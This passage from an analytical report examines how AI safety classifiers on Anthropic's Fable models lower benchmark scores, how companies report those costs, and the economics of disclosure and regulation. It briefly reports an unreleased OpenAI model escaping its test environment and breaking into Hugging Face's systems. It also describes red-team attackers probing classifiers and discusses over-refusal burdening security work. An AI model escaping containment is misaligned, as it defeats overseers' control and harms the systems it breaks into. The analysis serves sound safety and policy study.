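Opus 4.8 may be unusually weak on the flagged tasks. The cybersecurity classifiers flag work that resembles hacking, and Anthropic reports that Mythos is far ahead of Opus at skills such as developing exploits. The average gap between the two models on Terminal-Bench, 5.3 points, would then be much smaller than the gap on the tasks rerouted to Opus.

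The handover could also hurt performance. Opus 4.8 plans the whole task when it works alone, but after a fallback it takes over a half-finished job, perhaps with an approach it would not have chosen, and has less time before the time limit. Opus 4.8 also has its own safeguards, which may have stopped some of the same tasks a second time.

The shortfall could also be due to chance. If we treat every trial as independent, the standard error of the 3.7-point difference is about 2.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 8 points. Dividing by the fallback rate gives a loss of −4 to 39 points per flagged trial. The 2.6-point gap between the blend and the real score is only slightly larger than one standard error. These figures show at most that falling back probably lowered the score, and nobody outside Anthropic can determine by how much.

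Anthropic could narrow this down without new runs, because it already has five attempts by each of the three systems on every task. It could publish how often Mythos and Opus each succeeded on their own on the tasks where Fable fell back. If Opus alone did as badly as Fable, the tasks were hard for Opus. If Opus alone did much better, the handover caused the loss, and Anthropic might recover some of it by restarting flagged tasks from the beginning.

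### How outside testers scored Fable

If Anthropic had counted the 93 flagged trials as failures, Fable's Terminal-Bench score would have been about 70 instead of 84. Outside testers had to make the same scoring choice. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of the model, reports that in every test Fable refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, ran Fable on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Fable scored 93.18% with fallback and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The Mythos score used for comparison comes from Anthropic, whose test setup may have been slightly different.

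| System | Score on GPQA Diamond | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 without safeguards | 94.1% | What can the underlying model do? |
| Fable 5 with fallback | 93.18% | How good are the answers in an app that switches to Opus? |
| Fable 5, refusals counted as failures | 55.56% | How much does Fable answer correctly by itself? |

The classifiers lower the score by less than one point or more than 38, depending on the scoring rule. Somebody asking chemistry questions in Anthropic's app would hardly notice the classifiers, because the fallback model, Opus 4.8, is also very good at this kind of question. A developer who sent the same questions through the API without arranging a fallback would get no correct answer to nearly half of them.

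The two scores also give an estimate of how often the classifiers intervened. The 55.56% is 110 correct answers out of 198, and fallback to Opus adds about 75 more. If Opus got roughly 93% of the flagged questions right, the classifiers flagged about 80 questions, or 40% of the test. That is far above Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions, but the two are compatible because GPQA consists of biology, chemistry and physics questions, and most people talk to Claude about other things. The 40% figure is much more relevant to a chemistry department.

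A tester could also leave out the flagged questions. Fable would then have about 110 correct answers out of 118, or 93%. This is a reasonable way to measure the model on the questions it is allowed to answer, but it would make any classifier appear to have no effect on capability, however many questions it blocked.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Fable with fallback on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable came first, four points above Opus 4.8, at twice the price. This comparison helps Opus customers decide whether to upgrade, but it doesn't measure the capability cost of the classifiers, because Opus 4.8 is an older model. To measure that cost, Artificial Analysis would need to run Mythos on the same index, and Mythos is available only to vetted partners.

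Refusals also affected Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents. Counting a refusal as a failure penalizes an agent much more than a model answering separate questions, because one blocked step can ruin hours of work. In later experiments that Anthropic ran in September with Fable 5.1 on ProgramBench, the fallback model completed at least one step in 72% of the attempts, but fewer than 1% of all steps. If each switch to the fallback model had ended the attempt, Fable 5.1 would not have finished most of them.

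Outside testers' scores are also easy to get wrong. When a classifier intervened in Claude Code, the log recorded the switch to Opus as a separate event, so a tester who saved only the answers could credit Fable with work that Opus had done. Some testers withheld their private questions altogether because Anthropic had begun requiring 30-day retention of all traffic to these models. Anthropic introduced that rule to protect against misuse, so one safeguard made it harder to measure how much another reduces capability.

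Users without careful logs had even less evidence. Anthropic suspended access to both models for a time after launch. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that when Fable returned in July, many users became convinced that Anthropic had made it less intelligent. An outside benchmarking group reran its tests and found that the weights had not changed and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. A published fallback rate for coding tasks might have settled the argument sooner.

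### The safeguard that users could not see

The classifier for frontier AI development began as a different safeguard. In the first version of the June card, Anthropic disclosed that Fable would give weaker help with work such as building pretraining systems and designing AI chips. Unlike the other safeguards, these limits would "not be visible to the user", and Anthropic estimated that they would affect 0.03% of traffic.

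These safeguards worked by altering the model's capabilities while it was running. Fable itself would still answer, but less well than it could. Early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, and Anthropic says the model showed apparent distress as a result. The version Anthropic launched did not increase these signs of distress compared with the unmodified model.

Critics objected quickly. Within an hour of the card appearing on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, a commenter had quoted the passage about invisible safeguards. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a long review of the card on LessWrong, discussed the classifiers and other new safeguards first. Anthropic apologised and changed the safeguard so that flagged requests would visibly fall back to an Opus model, as requests about hacking and biology already did. It revised the card on June 11, two days after the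 launch.

Anthropic had disclosed the original safeguard in the card, so it was not a secret in the usual sense. Such a disclosure lets researchers, journalists and prospective customers judge a policy, but it doesn't alert a particular user when the policy has just affected their work, as a notice would.

An engineer might ask Fable why a large training run keeps crashing. If she sees that Opus has answered, she can discount the advice or try another company's model. But if Fable gives a weaker answer without telling her, she may spend a day following it, and she can't tell whether the answer was deliberately limited or just mistaken. Having read the card would help only a little, because she would know that Anthropic weakened some answers about AI development but not which ones. She might then distrust all of them, including those the safeguard didn't affect.

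That last effect could reach many more people than the 0.03% estimate covers, because the estimate counts only the answers that the safeguard changed. It leaves out the time other users might spend wondering whether theirs were changed. Anthropic aimed the safeguard narrowly at frontier development and expected it not to affect the vast majority of AI research. A university student training a small model was therefore unlikely to get a changed answer, but had no way to check.

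Hidden safeguards also prevent outside testers from measuring their effect. A tester can count refusals and, with good logs, fallbacks, but an answer that the developer has deliberately made worse looks like any other bad answer. The tester would probably conclude that Fable was poor at machine-learning engineering. Only someone with access to both versions could identify the safeguard as the cause.

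There is a reasonable security argument for hiding a safeguard, since an attacker who learns that a classifier has blocked a request can reword it and try again. In Anthropic's own robustness test, an automated attacker gets up to 400 calls to the model, learns when it has been blocked, and can go back to an earlier point in the conversation. Silent weakening would give the attacker much less feedback. But Anthropic was willing to tell users when it diverted requests about biology or cyberattacks, where a successful attacker could do great harm, and it is hard to see why the argument would apply to chip design and not to those.

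The safeguards section of the revised June card describes only the visible version. Anthropic kept a brief account of the original in the changelog and in a section on the model's welfare, where few customers would look for limitations. Without the changelog, someone comparing tests from June 10 and June 12 would not know the product had changed in between.

### What Anthropic reported for the 5.1 and 5.2 versions

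Anthropic again released two versions in September but published fewer paired scores. The summary table for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has one column for both versions, and only one of its 14 rows has two scores. For the other rows, readers have to search the card's text to find out which version was tested. For example, Anthropic tested Fable on SWE-bench Pro and Mythos on research mathematics.

The exception is Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer set of 66 tasks with an emphasis on scientific and engineering work.

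| Generation | Mythos | Fable | Apparent cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 42% | 3 points |
| 5.1 | 60.9% | 55.8% | 5.1 points |

The gap between Fable's and Mythos's scores appears to have grown. The increase may be real, because in September Fable still sent flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, and diverting a task loses more capability as the main model improves and the fallback model stays the same. However, Anthropic gives standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points for each score, so the difference between a 3-point and a 5-point gap could easily be noise. The benchmark's public leaderboard lists Fable 5 at 44.5%, about the same as Mythos 5 in Anthropic's tests, so having someone else run the test changed Fable's score by nearly as much as the classifiers appeared to.

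The 5.1-point gap is about two standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that the classifiers lowered the score on these tasks, but weaker evidence about command-line work in general. The standard errors match what one would get by treating each of the hundreds of trials as independent, but the trials cover only 66 different tasks. A few tasks that reliably trigger a classifier could produce much of the gap, and another set of 66 might contain no such tasks.

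Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened", in a launch-page footnote that paddo quotes. This is close to the disclosure a buyer would want, since it links a measured loss to a named safeguard. paddo points out that the benchmark mainly covers subjects like computational biology, physics simulation and graphics-chip performance, and concludes that the entire loss fell on work the safeguards were never meant to affect.

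That conclusion is a little too strong. Anthropic says the tasks emphasise those subjects, so a few may involve security. But by calling the safeguards less precise, Anthropic more or less concedes that they caught tasks they should have let through. The word "earlier" also suggests that Anthropic ran the test before finishing the classifiers it released. If so, the 5.1 points may overstate the capability lost to somebody who bought Fable 5.1 in September.

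According to paddo, Anthropic said that its new cybersecurity safeguards produced about 60% fewer false positives than before, and that its biology safeguards triggered 85% less often on harmless questions. These are large improvements, but without the starting rates a customer can't tell how often harmless requests will still be blocked. A 60% reduction might mean going from 10 wrongly blocked requests in 100 to four, or from 10 in 10,000 to four. According to the card, Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, Anthropic's next model down.

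The September scores also treat safeguard interventions differently from one test to another. On OSWorld 2.0 and AutomationBench, which test computer use and office automation, Fable scored zero whenever a safeguard intervened, according to the card as quoted by paddo. In the ProgramBench experiments with teams of agents, Opus 5 took over. In a test of the model's behaviour, Opus 4.8 took over for cybersecurity, and Opus 5 for biology and AI development. Each choice is defensible, but the zeros probably make Fable look worse than it would to somebody using an app with automatic fallback, and readers comparing scores across tests may not realise that the rule has changed.

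Some customers can still use part of the capability that the classifiers block. Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers. A security team can use the stronger model's findings but can't give it arbitrary instructions. Fable 5.1 also lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, though it still blocks the same search in compiled programs, where Anthropic thinks attackers benefit more. Neither change would affect Fable's Terminal-Bench score unless the tasks included this kind of work.

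Falling back to another model can also make the system slightly less safe. In September's tests of attacks on agents, Anthropic ran Fable with its public safeguards on. In one coding test, the fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and no attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable answered itself. In another, against a stronger attacker, every successful attack came through the fallback model. paddo argues from this that the classifiers send the most dangerous requests to the model least able to resist them.

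Selection probably explains part of that pattern. The classifiers divert the requests that look most like attacks, so the ones left for Fable may have been easier to resist. Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour is a better test because it compared the two versions on the same scenarios. Anthropic found minor regressions in Fable, because the model that handles diverted requests is sometimes less well behaved, but noted that this model is also less capable of helping with anything harmful. The effect is small, but somebody who saw only a five-point drop in capability would assume that the safeguards had made Fable safer in every respect.

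In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), again presents them as the same underlying model, with cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the public version. It opens by jointly crediting them with several achievements, including solving two open problems in black hole physics and formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The safeguards don't target physics or mathematics, so the public version could plausibly have done both. In an early review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) called Mythos 5.2, which most readers can't use, the world's most powerful model.

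Some of the most striking benchmark results that Anthropic advertises, however, are for the version the public can buy. It reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. A customer choosing between these products needs Fable's score, which already includes any loss caused by the classifiers. To measure that loss, a researcher would need Mythos 5.2's score on the same projects and the share of projects in which a classifier intervened.

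## Why a company might understate or overstate the cost

An AI company can gain from making the capability cost of its safeguards look smaller or larger than it is, depending on who will read the figure. Customers want a capable product, so a low reported cost helps sales. A lawmaker considering a new safety requirement may drop it if the cost looks high enough. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have caught a company deliberately misreporting such a cost. Some of these motives are supported by good evidence, while others are only inferred from what a company would gain.

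### Customers who see a safeguard as a defect

The clearest evidence of pressure from customers comes from computer security. In *The safety penalty*, written in August for Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, Bianco (2026) complains that guardrails meant to protect the public get in the way of legitimate security work. Bianco calls this friction the "safety penalty". For example, a model might refuse to take apart malware, forcing an analyst to do it by hand during an attack. Bianco accepts that guardrails suit ordinary businesses but calls them a bug for defenders.

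In the main example, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Bianco, the cloud-hosted model that Hugging Face normally used refused to help investigate. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model with fewer restrictions, and this delayed its response.

Cisco has a commercial interest in the argument. Talos sells incident-response services, and a security team is more likely to buy them if it fears its AI model will refuse to help in an emergency. Cisco was also among the partners that received an early Mythos model in April, so refusals may have affected it less than many of Bianco's readers. The Hugging Face case shows that a refusal can slow an emergency response, but not how often this happens. The refusals that Campbell and colleagues counted are better evidence that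 the problem is common, though they came from 2024 models.

If buyers think as Bianco does, they will see a ten-point drop on security tasks as a defect. They can also switch to open models, which Bianco argues have closed most of the reasoning gap that once made closed models' restrictions worth accepting. A company that expects buyers to react this way has a motive to publish a low figure or none.

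Anthropic has felt this pressure. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company tried to relax some safeguards in September after customers complained about how often its models refused. Anthropic advertised the change as a percentage reduction in interventions, which sounds good whatever the starting rate was. In the same week, OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow, pause or stop a user's task. So a company under similar pressure can volunteer bad news, though the warning, as Axios reports it, included no estimate of how often customers would be interrupted.

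Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so they also had investors to worry about. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow Anthropic's releases or limit how it makes money from its most capable models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that the company was downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This is the closest thing to direct evidence of understatement, but it is one commentator's view of the document's general tone and doesn't concern a measured capability cost.

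Understating the cost may not work for long. Customers who get refusals every day already know about them, and Bianco advises security teams to track their models' refusal rates themselves. Silence can also hurt a company whose costs are low. Anthropic's newer classifier system refused only about one conversation in 2,000, but someone who had heard only complaints would probably guess a much higher rate. A company has the strongest motive to hide a cost that is large but falls on a few customers, because most buyers will never notice it.

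### Expense, attackers and lawsuits

Companies have other plausible reasons not to disclose capability costs, but there is much less evidence for them. One is the expense of testing many versions of a system, though this is a weak reason for the largest companies. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, and rerunning a benchmark with a classifier switched off would use a tiny fraction of that.

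A company may be shorter of chips than of money. When Anthropic restricted an early Mythos model in April, Richard Whaling of the security startup Charlemagne Labs suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to offer it widely, according to Fortune (2026). A company in that position might reasonably not want to use computing power on a version it will never sell. That is a good reason not to pretrain a second model without a data filter, but a weak reason to withhold a classifier's capability cost.

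Detailed figures might also help people get round safeguards by giving clues about which protection matters most for a given subject. This is also an inference, and it is less convincing where attackers have alternatives. Bianco points out that attackers mostly don't need to defeat a safeguard, because they can use an open model that doesn't refuse them. The concern is more serious for abilities that only the leading closed models have. Even there, it is a reason to publish less detail, but not to understate the total.

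Lawyers and regulators could also use a high published capability cost against a company. A customer might sue because a product was less capable than its advertised scores suggested. The US Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business claims, might ask why the company advertised scores from a version without the safeguards in the product customers get.

In a negligence case, though, a low cost could do the damage. American courts sometimes ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. By this test, leaving it out is negligent if:

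*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the burden of taking the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose a company leaves out a classifier and somebody uses its model in an attack. If the company had published a capability cost of half a point for that classifier, *B* would look tiny and the victims would have a stronger case. Fear of lawsuits could lead a company to overstate a cost or avoid measuring it. Staying silent also carries some legal risk, because investors can sue a company that left something important out of its prospectus.

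### Why silence can give a company away

Economists have argued that a company with something to hide gains nothing by staying silent. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who has data about a product and earns more when the customer buys more. He can withhold any of the data but can't misreport it, perhaps because the customer can ask for a demonstration or because the law forbids false advertising. Milgrom showed that if communication is free and the customer can tell when something is missing, the customer will assume the missing data are very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by revealing everything. Sanford Grossman independently reached the same result that year.

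Suppose the safeguards at four AI labs reduce capability by 0, 2, 5 and 10 points. Buyers know these four figures but not which lab each belongs to, so they assume the average for any lab that doesn't disclose its own.

| Step | Costs of the silent labs | What buyers assume about each | Labs that now publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 2, 5, 10 | 4.25 | Those with costs of 0 and 2 |
| 2 | 5, 10 | 7.5 | The one with a cost of 5 |
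| 3 | 10 | 10 | None |

If buyers assume that each lab that hasn't published has the average cost of that group, then at first the labs with costs of 0 and 2 look worse than they are, so they publish. The average for the remaining two is 7.5, so the lab with a cost of 5 now looks worse than it is and publishes too. Buyers then know that the last lab's cost is 10, even if it doesn't publish. This process is called unravelling.

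The argument also applies to vague statements. Milgrom's salesman may give a range instead of a number, as long as the range includes the true value. A fully sceptical customer would assume the worst value in the range. When Anthropic said that Fable 5's classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, such a customer would have assumed a rate just under 5%. If the true rate had been 1%, Anthropic would have done better to say so.

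If unravelling worked well for AI safeguards, most labs would already publish their capability costs. They don't, so at least one of the assumptions behind unravelling must be wrong.

### Why companies can stay silent anyway

Buyers often can't tell whether a lab has measured the cost. Ronald Dye's 1985 paper *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* showed that this kind of uncertainty lets a company with bad news keep quiet and pass for one with no news.

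To see the effect, suppose there are eight labs, two at each of the four costs, and only one lab in each pair has measured its cost. The four labs that haven't measured are silent because they have nothing to report, and their average cost is 4.25. If the lab that has measured a cost of 10 joins them, the average of the five silent labs is:

(0 + 2 + 5 + 10 + 10) ÷ 5 = 5.4

The lab that has measured a cost of 5 is still slightly better off publishing. But the lab with a cost of 10 can now stay silent, because buyers can't distinguish it from labs that never ran the test, and they treat it as if its cost were 5.4. This probably describes the AI industry fairly well, since the comparisons take a lot of work and a lab could easily not have made them.

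Unravelling also stops early if publishing can reduce a company's earnings, a case Dye (1986) analyzed in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*. Suppose that in the original example with four labs, publishing does as much commercial damage as three extra points of capability cost. The labs with costs of 0 and 2 eventually publish, because buyers would otherwise assume a much higher cost. The lab with a cost of 5 could improve its reputation by only 2.5 points, so it stays silent along with the lab at 10.

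Buyers may not notice when a company leaves out a cost. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which some participants had private information and could choose whether to reveal it to others. They revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the others were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on how their guesses had turned out.

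AI customers get very little feedback of this kind. Someone who buys a used car from an evasive seller soon finds out what was wrong with it, but a company that buys access to a language model may never find out how well the model would have performed without its safeguards. It may not even notice when a safeguard has acted, as with the hidden one that Anthropic first built into Fable 5. If buyers keep assuming a capability cost of 4.25 for every lab that doesn't publish, the labs with costs of 5 and 10 can stay silent indefinitely.

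The example also assumes that everybody prefers a low cost. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) discusses what happens when a company is unsure what its audience wants. A security firm would welcome a cost of zero, but a school choosing a chatbot for children might suspect that the chatbot had few safeguards. A lab that doesn't know which of them will read its figure may prefer to withhold it and let each assume a moderate cost.

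The salesman in Milgrom's model can't lie, but an AI lab could publish a false capability cost, because customers don't have the version without safeguards and can't easily check the figure. Customers might also disbelieve an honest figure. If they did, even a lab with a cost of zero would gain little by publishing, and the unravelling would not begin.

### Overstating the cost to resist regulation

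A company that opposes a proposed safety requirement has a motive to exaggerate its cost. The company knows more about its own systems than the regulator does, and a high estimate may persuade the regulator to weaken the rule. By the time anyone can check the estimate, the decision is usually years old. No record of predicted and actual costs exists yet for AI safety rules, but researchers have compared the two for many rules on pollution and workplace safety.

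Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, found that regulators overestimated the total cost of 14 of 28 rules and underestimated it for three. In an earlier draft (1999), they said they had left out industry's own predictions because companies might overstate costs strategically.

*Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) reviewed other studies, including Hart Hodges's study of mostly industry predictions and one by the US Office of Management and Budget.

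| Study | Whose predictions | Rules compared | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodges, 1997 | Mainly industry | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Harrington and colleagues, 2000 | Regulators | 28 | 14 | 3 |
| OMB, 2005 | Regulators | 40 | 16 | 12 |

In 11 of Hodges's 12 cases, the predicted cost was more than double the later cost. Simpson also cites a European study that found industry's predictions consistently too high. The best-known case is the American limit on sulphur dioxide from power stations. Early industry estimates reached $1,500 per ton, but by early 1999 a permit to emit a ton cost about $150, according to Harrington and colleagues' draft.

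The evidence that regulators overestimate costs is much weaker. The OMB's results are fairly balanced between overestimates and underestimates, and nine of its rules came from Harrington and colleagues' study, so the two are not independent. Simpson, an economist at the US Environmental Protection Agency, also shows that predictions can be too high most of the time without being biased. Suppose a regulator predicts that five rules will cost $100 million each. If four cost $80 million each and the fifth costs $180 million, the predictions were too high four times out of five but right on average.

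Averaging the ratio of predicted to actual cost is misleading too. If the regulator predicts $100 million and the cost is equally likely to be $50 million or $150 million, the prediction is unbiased. But the two ratios, 2 and 0.67, average 1.33, which looks like a 33% overestimate.

Simpson ran a better test on 18 pairs of figures, fitting a line that relates predicted costs to later costs. Unbiased predictions should give a line through zero with a slope of one, and the data were consistent with that, although a test on so few pairs could easily have missed a moderate bias. The result does show that a regulator shouldn't automatically mark down its own estimates. The evidence for marking down industry's estimates is considerably better.

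Some predictions were too high because people found cheaper ways to comply. Harrington and colleagues' draft describes a limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene that was expected to require destroying at least 17,000 cattle. Farmers adapted, and only three cows had to be destroyed. Similarly, when American officials first estimated the cost of phasing out CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, nobody had a commercial way to make the substitute that most new car air conditioners would soon use.

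AI safeguards can also become less burdensome, as Anthropic's classifiers did. But a prediction that later looks wrong may have been about right when it was made. Harrington and colleagues point out that industry's protests often delay a rule, and engineers use the delay to find cheaper methods. A lab that says a new requirement would lower its model's performance by ten points may be honestly describing the effect of imposing it immediately.

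Rules can also cost less than predicted because they achieve less. In the published study, the two main federal agencies overestimated the cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, about as often as they underestimated it. Much of the error in total cost came from misjudging how much pollution there was to remove or how many firms would comply, so some of the expected benefits were missing too. The Cato Institute's *Presume Much* summarises a later set of reviews, which found that regulators had overestimated the benefits of 10 of 22 rules by at least 25%. Similarly, if AI companies complied with a safety rule by switching on a weak filter, the rule's capability cost would be low because the filter would do little.

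Harrington and colleagues found that estimates of unit costs were consistently too high for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, which let companies choose how to comply. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) similarly concludes from the Environmental Protection Agency's reappraisal of its mercury rule that flexibility about methods may lower the cost. A company could overstate the cost of a rule that sets a safety target by considering only the least efficient way of meeting it.

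These studies apply most directly to predictions about future requirements. A company measuring how its current classifier affects a benchmark isn't predicting anything, and an outsider with access to the model with and without the classifier could check the result immediately. A company could therefore overstate a cost more easily in a response to a government consultation than in a system card.

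Harrington and colleagues note that a company that could gain from a regulation would have a reason to understate its cost. The chemical company du Pont, for example, held patents on promising substitutes for CFCs, so a phase-out offered it a chance to gain market share. A lab with an unusually efficient classifier could gain in the same way from a law that required one, and it would want lawmakers to believe that every lab could comply at little cost.

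### Safety as a selling point or an excuse

A company might also overstate a cost to show that it takes safety seriously. Economists call this a costly signal, an action that convinces people because a less committed company would not make the same sacrifice. The City AM headline *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* describes Anthropic promoting its protections at a time when some of its own researchers were warning publicly that AI could kill everyone. A company in that position has good reason to look willing to make sacrifices.

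But Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as playing down those sacrifices. The two messages are compatible, because a company would like regulators to think its safeguards are strong and investors to think they sacrifice little. This is evidence that companies advertise strong safeguards, not that they inflate capability costs. A high capability cost would also be poor proof of safety, since a crude filter can hamper doctors while barely slowing a determined attacker.

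Companies have more reason to publicise an intended reduction in ability, such as the lower hacking score Moonshot reported for Kimi K3.1 Pro, than an unintended one. A large loss of dangerous ability makes a company look responsible, so readers should be as cautious about large figures for intended reductions as about small figures for unintended ones.

Exaggerating the gap between a public model and a restricted one could make the restricted one seem more powerful and desirable. Whaling's comment about Mythos raises a related suspicion, that a company might present a shortage of chips partly as a safety measure. But Whaling shared Anthropic's safety concerns and offered no direct evidence about its computing capacity. Anthropic's published scores also don't fit well with the idea that it exaggerated the gap. In June, Fable 5 was no more than 3.7 points behind Mythos 5 on any test with scores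 for both, and a company trying to make Mythos look exceptional could have chosen tests with much larger gaps. Exaggerating the gap would also have made the product that most of its customers can buy look worse.

A company could also blame safety for an ordinary failure. If a new model is worse at coding than the last one, the company would look better blaming a safety intervention than admitting that training went badly. There is no good evidence that any lab has done this, but the opportunity exists because several things usually go wrong at once. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to problems with Fable's data-retention rule, a safety measure, and to unpopular Opus models and an impressive rival from OpenAI. A company in that situation could emphasise whichever cause was least embarrassing.

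A company might overstate the cost of safeguards to excuse a model's poor results, and testing the model with and without them would show how much they contributed. Suppose a company's old model scored 78 on a coding test, its new one scores 74, and the company blames refusal training for the drop. If the new model scores 75 without refusal training, then refusal training accounts for one point of the four, and the company has to explain the other three.

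### How an honest company can mislead

Even an honest company has to decide what would have happened without the safeguard. In a draft, Harrington and colleagues call this choice of baseline somewhat arbitrary even for regulations that economists have studied closely. For example, predictions of the cost of the sulphur dioxide limits did not account for about two million tons of reductions that would have happened anyway, partly because railway deregulation made low-sulphur coal cheaper to transport.

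Suppose a lab's model scores 80 without safeguards, 78 with refusal training, and 76 once the lab adds a classifier that a new law requires. If the lab says that complying with the law lowered the score by four points, it overstates the cost by two, because it had already chosen to use refusal training. *Do Regulatory Agencies Overestimate the Compliance Costs of Their Regulations?*, a paper submitted to the OMB, lists a similar mistake among regulators, who often fail to allow for what earlier rules already required. The lab could just as easily understate the cost. If it had added the classifier a year early because it expected the law, comparing its product just before and just after the law took effect would show no drop in score.

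The choice of unit can also change whether an estimate looks too high or too low. Harrington and colleagues' draft gives an invented example of a pollution rule whose cost is overestimated, underestimated or exactly right, depending on which unit is used.

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Number of plants | 100 | 200 |
| Pollution removed per plant | 75 units | 25 units |
| Cost per plant | $200,000 | $100,000 |
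| Total cost | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost per unit of pollution removed | $2,667 | $4,000 |

The cost per plant was half the prediction, the total cost was exactly as predicted, and each unit of pollution cost 50% more to remove than predicted. An AI company must also choose whether to report a classifier's cost per conversation, across all its customers, or per attack prevented. A classifier that blocks very few harmless conversations can still have a high cost per attack prevented if it stops almost no attacks.

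Benchmarks can also understate or overstate the cost. Coding tests can miss a safeguard's effect on a biologist's work, while over-refusal tests can make the model seem less useful than it is. A company that checks carefully for over-refusal will write harmless questions that sound dangerous, because a model is most likely to refuse those. If the model refuses 15% of them, a reader might think the product is nearly unusable. But if only one real request in 500 resembles those questions, the refusals affect 0.03% of requests.

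Even a careful choice between safeguards can bias the published cost. Harrington and colleagues' draft describes this problem, a version of the "winner's curse", in large government projects. Planners choose the components that look cheapest, and some look cheap only because somebody underestimated their cost. The estimated total then tends to be too low, even if every estimate was honest.

Suppose a lab tests five candidate filters that all truly lower scores by three points. Each measurement has a standard error of 1.4 points, and the errors are independent. The lowest of five such measurements is on average 1.16 standard errors below the true value, so the filter that looks best will appear to lower scores by only about 1.4 points. If the lab picks that filter and publishes that measurement, it will typically report less than half the real drop. It can avoid this by testing the chosen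 filter again on new tasks and publishing only the second result.

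## How published costs could change the pressure to cut safety

Publishing an accurate capability cost could still make AI less safe by showing companies how much capability their models would gain if they dropped a safeguard. Buyers who had never thought about safety classifiers may also start asking for models without them.

Publication could also reduce the pressure to cut safety. Buyers who overestimate the damage safeguards do would learn from a small published figure that they were wrong, and labs with safeguards that reduce capability less would win customers from labs with cruder ones. Whether publication raises or lowers the pressure depends largely on what people believed before they saw the number.

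### When a number saves a safeguard and when it ends one

A simple model makes the disagreement clearer. A lab gets some private benefit from a safeguard, such as fewer lawsuits, less embarrassment and a workforce that believes in what it is doing. It also loses sales, because buyers will pay less for a product they think is weaker. The lab keeps the safeguard if:

private benefit > sales lost to the cost that buyers perceive

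Let each point of perceived capability cost lose the lab $1 million of sales a month, and measure the benefit in the same unit.

| Safeguard | Private benefit | True cost | Perceived cost | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One that buyers fear | 3 | 2 | 5 | Lab drops it | Lab keeps it |
| One that buyers overlook | 3 | 4 | 1 | Lab keeps it | Lab drops it |

Publishing the cost of a safeguard changes a lab's decision only when the lab's private benefit lies between the true cost and the cost buyers perceive. A lab that gets a benefit of 6 keeps both safeguards whatever buyers think, and a lab that gets 0.5 drops both.

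Buyers who know nothing about a particular lab may assume that its safeguards have the average capability cost. They then overestimate the cost of safeguards that reduce capability only slightly and underestimate the cost of those that reduce it a lot. Publishing the actual costs corrects both errors, so labs tend to keep the low-cost safeguards and drop the high-cost ones. This would be an improvement if both kinds protected people equally well, but some filters have a low cost because they do very little, and some dangers may have no low-cost remedy yet.

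Dropping a costly safeguard is sometimes right. If it takes $4 million a month of value away from users and prevents $3.5 million of harm, people are better off without it. But a lab's private benefit doesn't include most of the harm that a safeguard prevents for people who never use its model. If the same safeguard instead prevented $10 million of harm a month, the lab might count only $3 million of that, and an accurate cost figure would lead it to drop a safeguard worth more than twice its cost.

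The model probably exaggerates how much a published number matters, since regular users have already noticed some of the capability loss. Labs also keep or drop safeguards for reasons unrelated to sales. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats lost usefulness as an important predictor of whether a safety measure is politically feasible, but possibly less than half of the explanation.

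Adding a rival makes the danger worse. Suppose two labs have the same safeguard and each gets a benefit of 3 from it. If both keep it or both drop it, they sell equally well. If only one drops it, that lab takes sales from the other equal to the perceived cost. When everybody learns that the cost is 4, the payoffs (lab A's first) are:

| | Lab B keeps it | Lab B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A keeps it** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
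| **Lab A drops it** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

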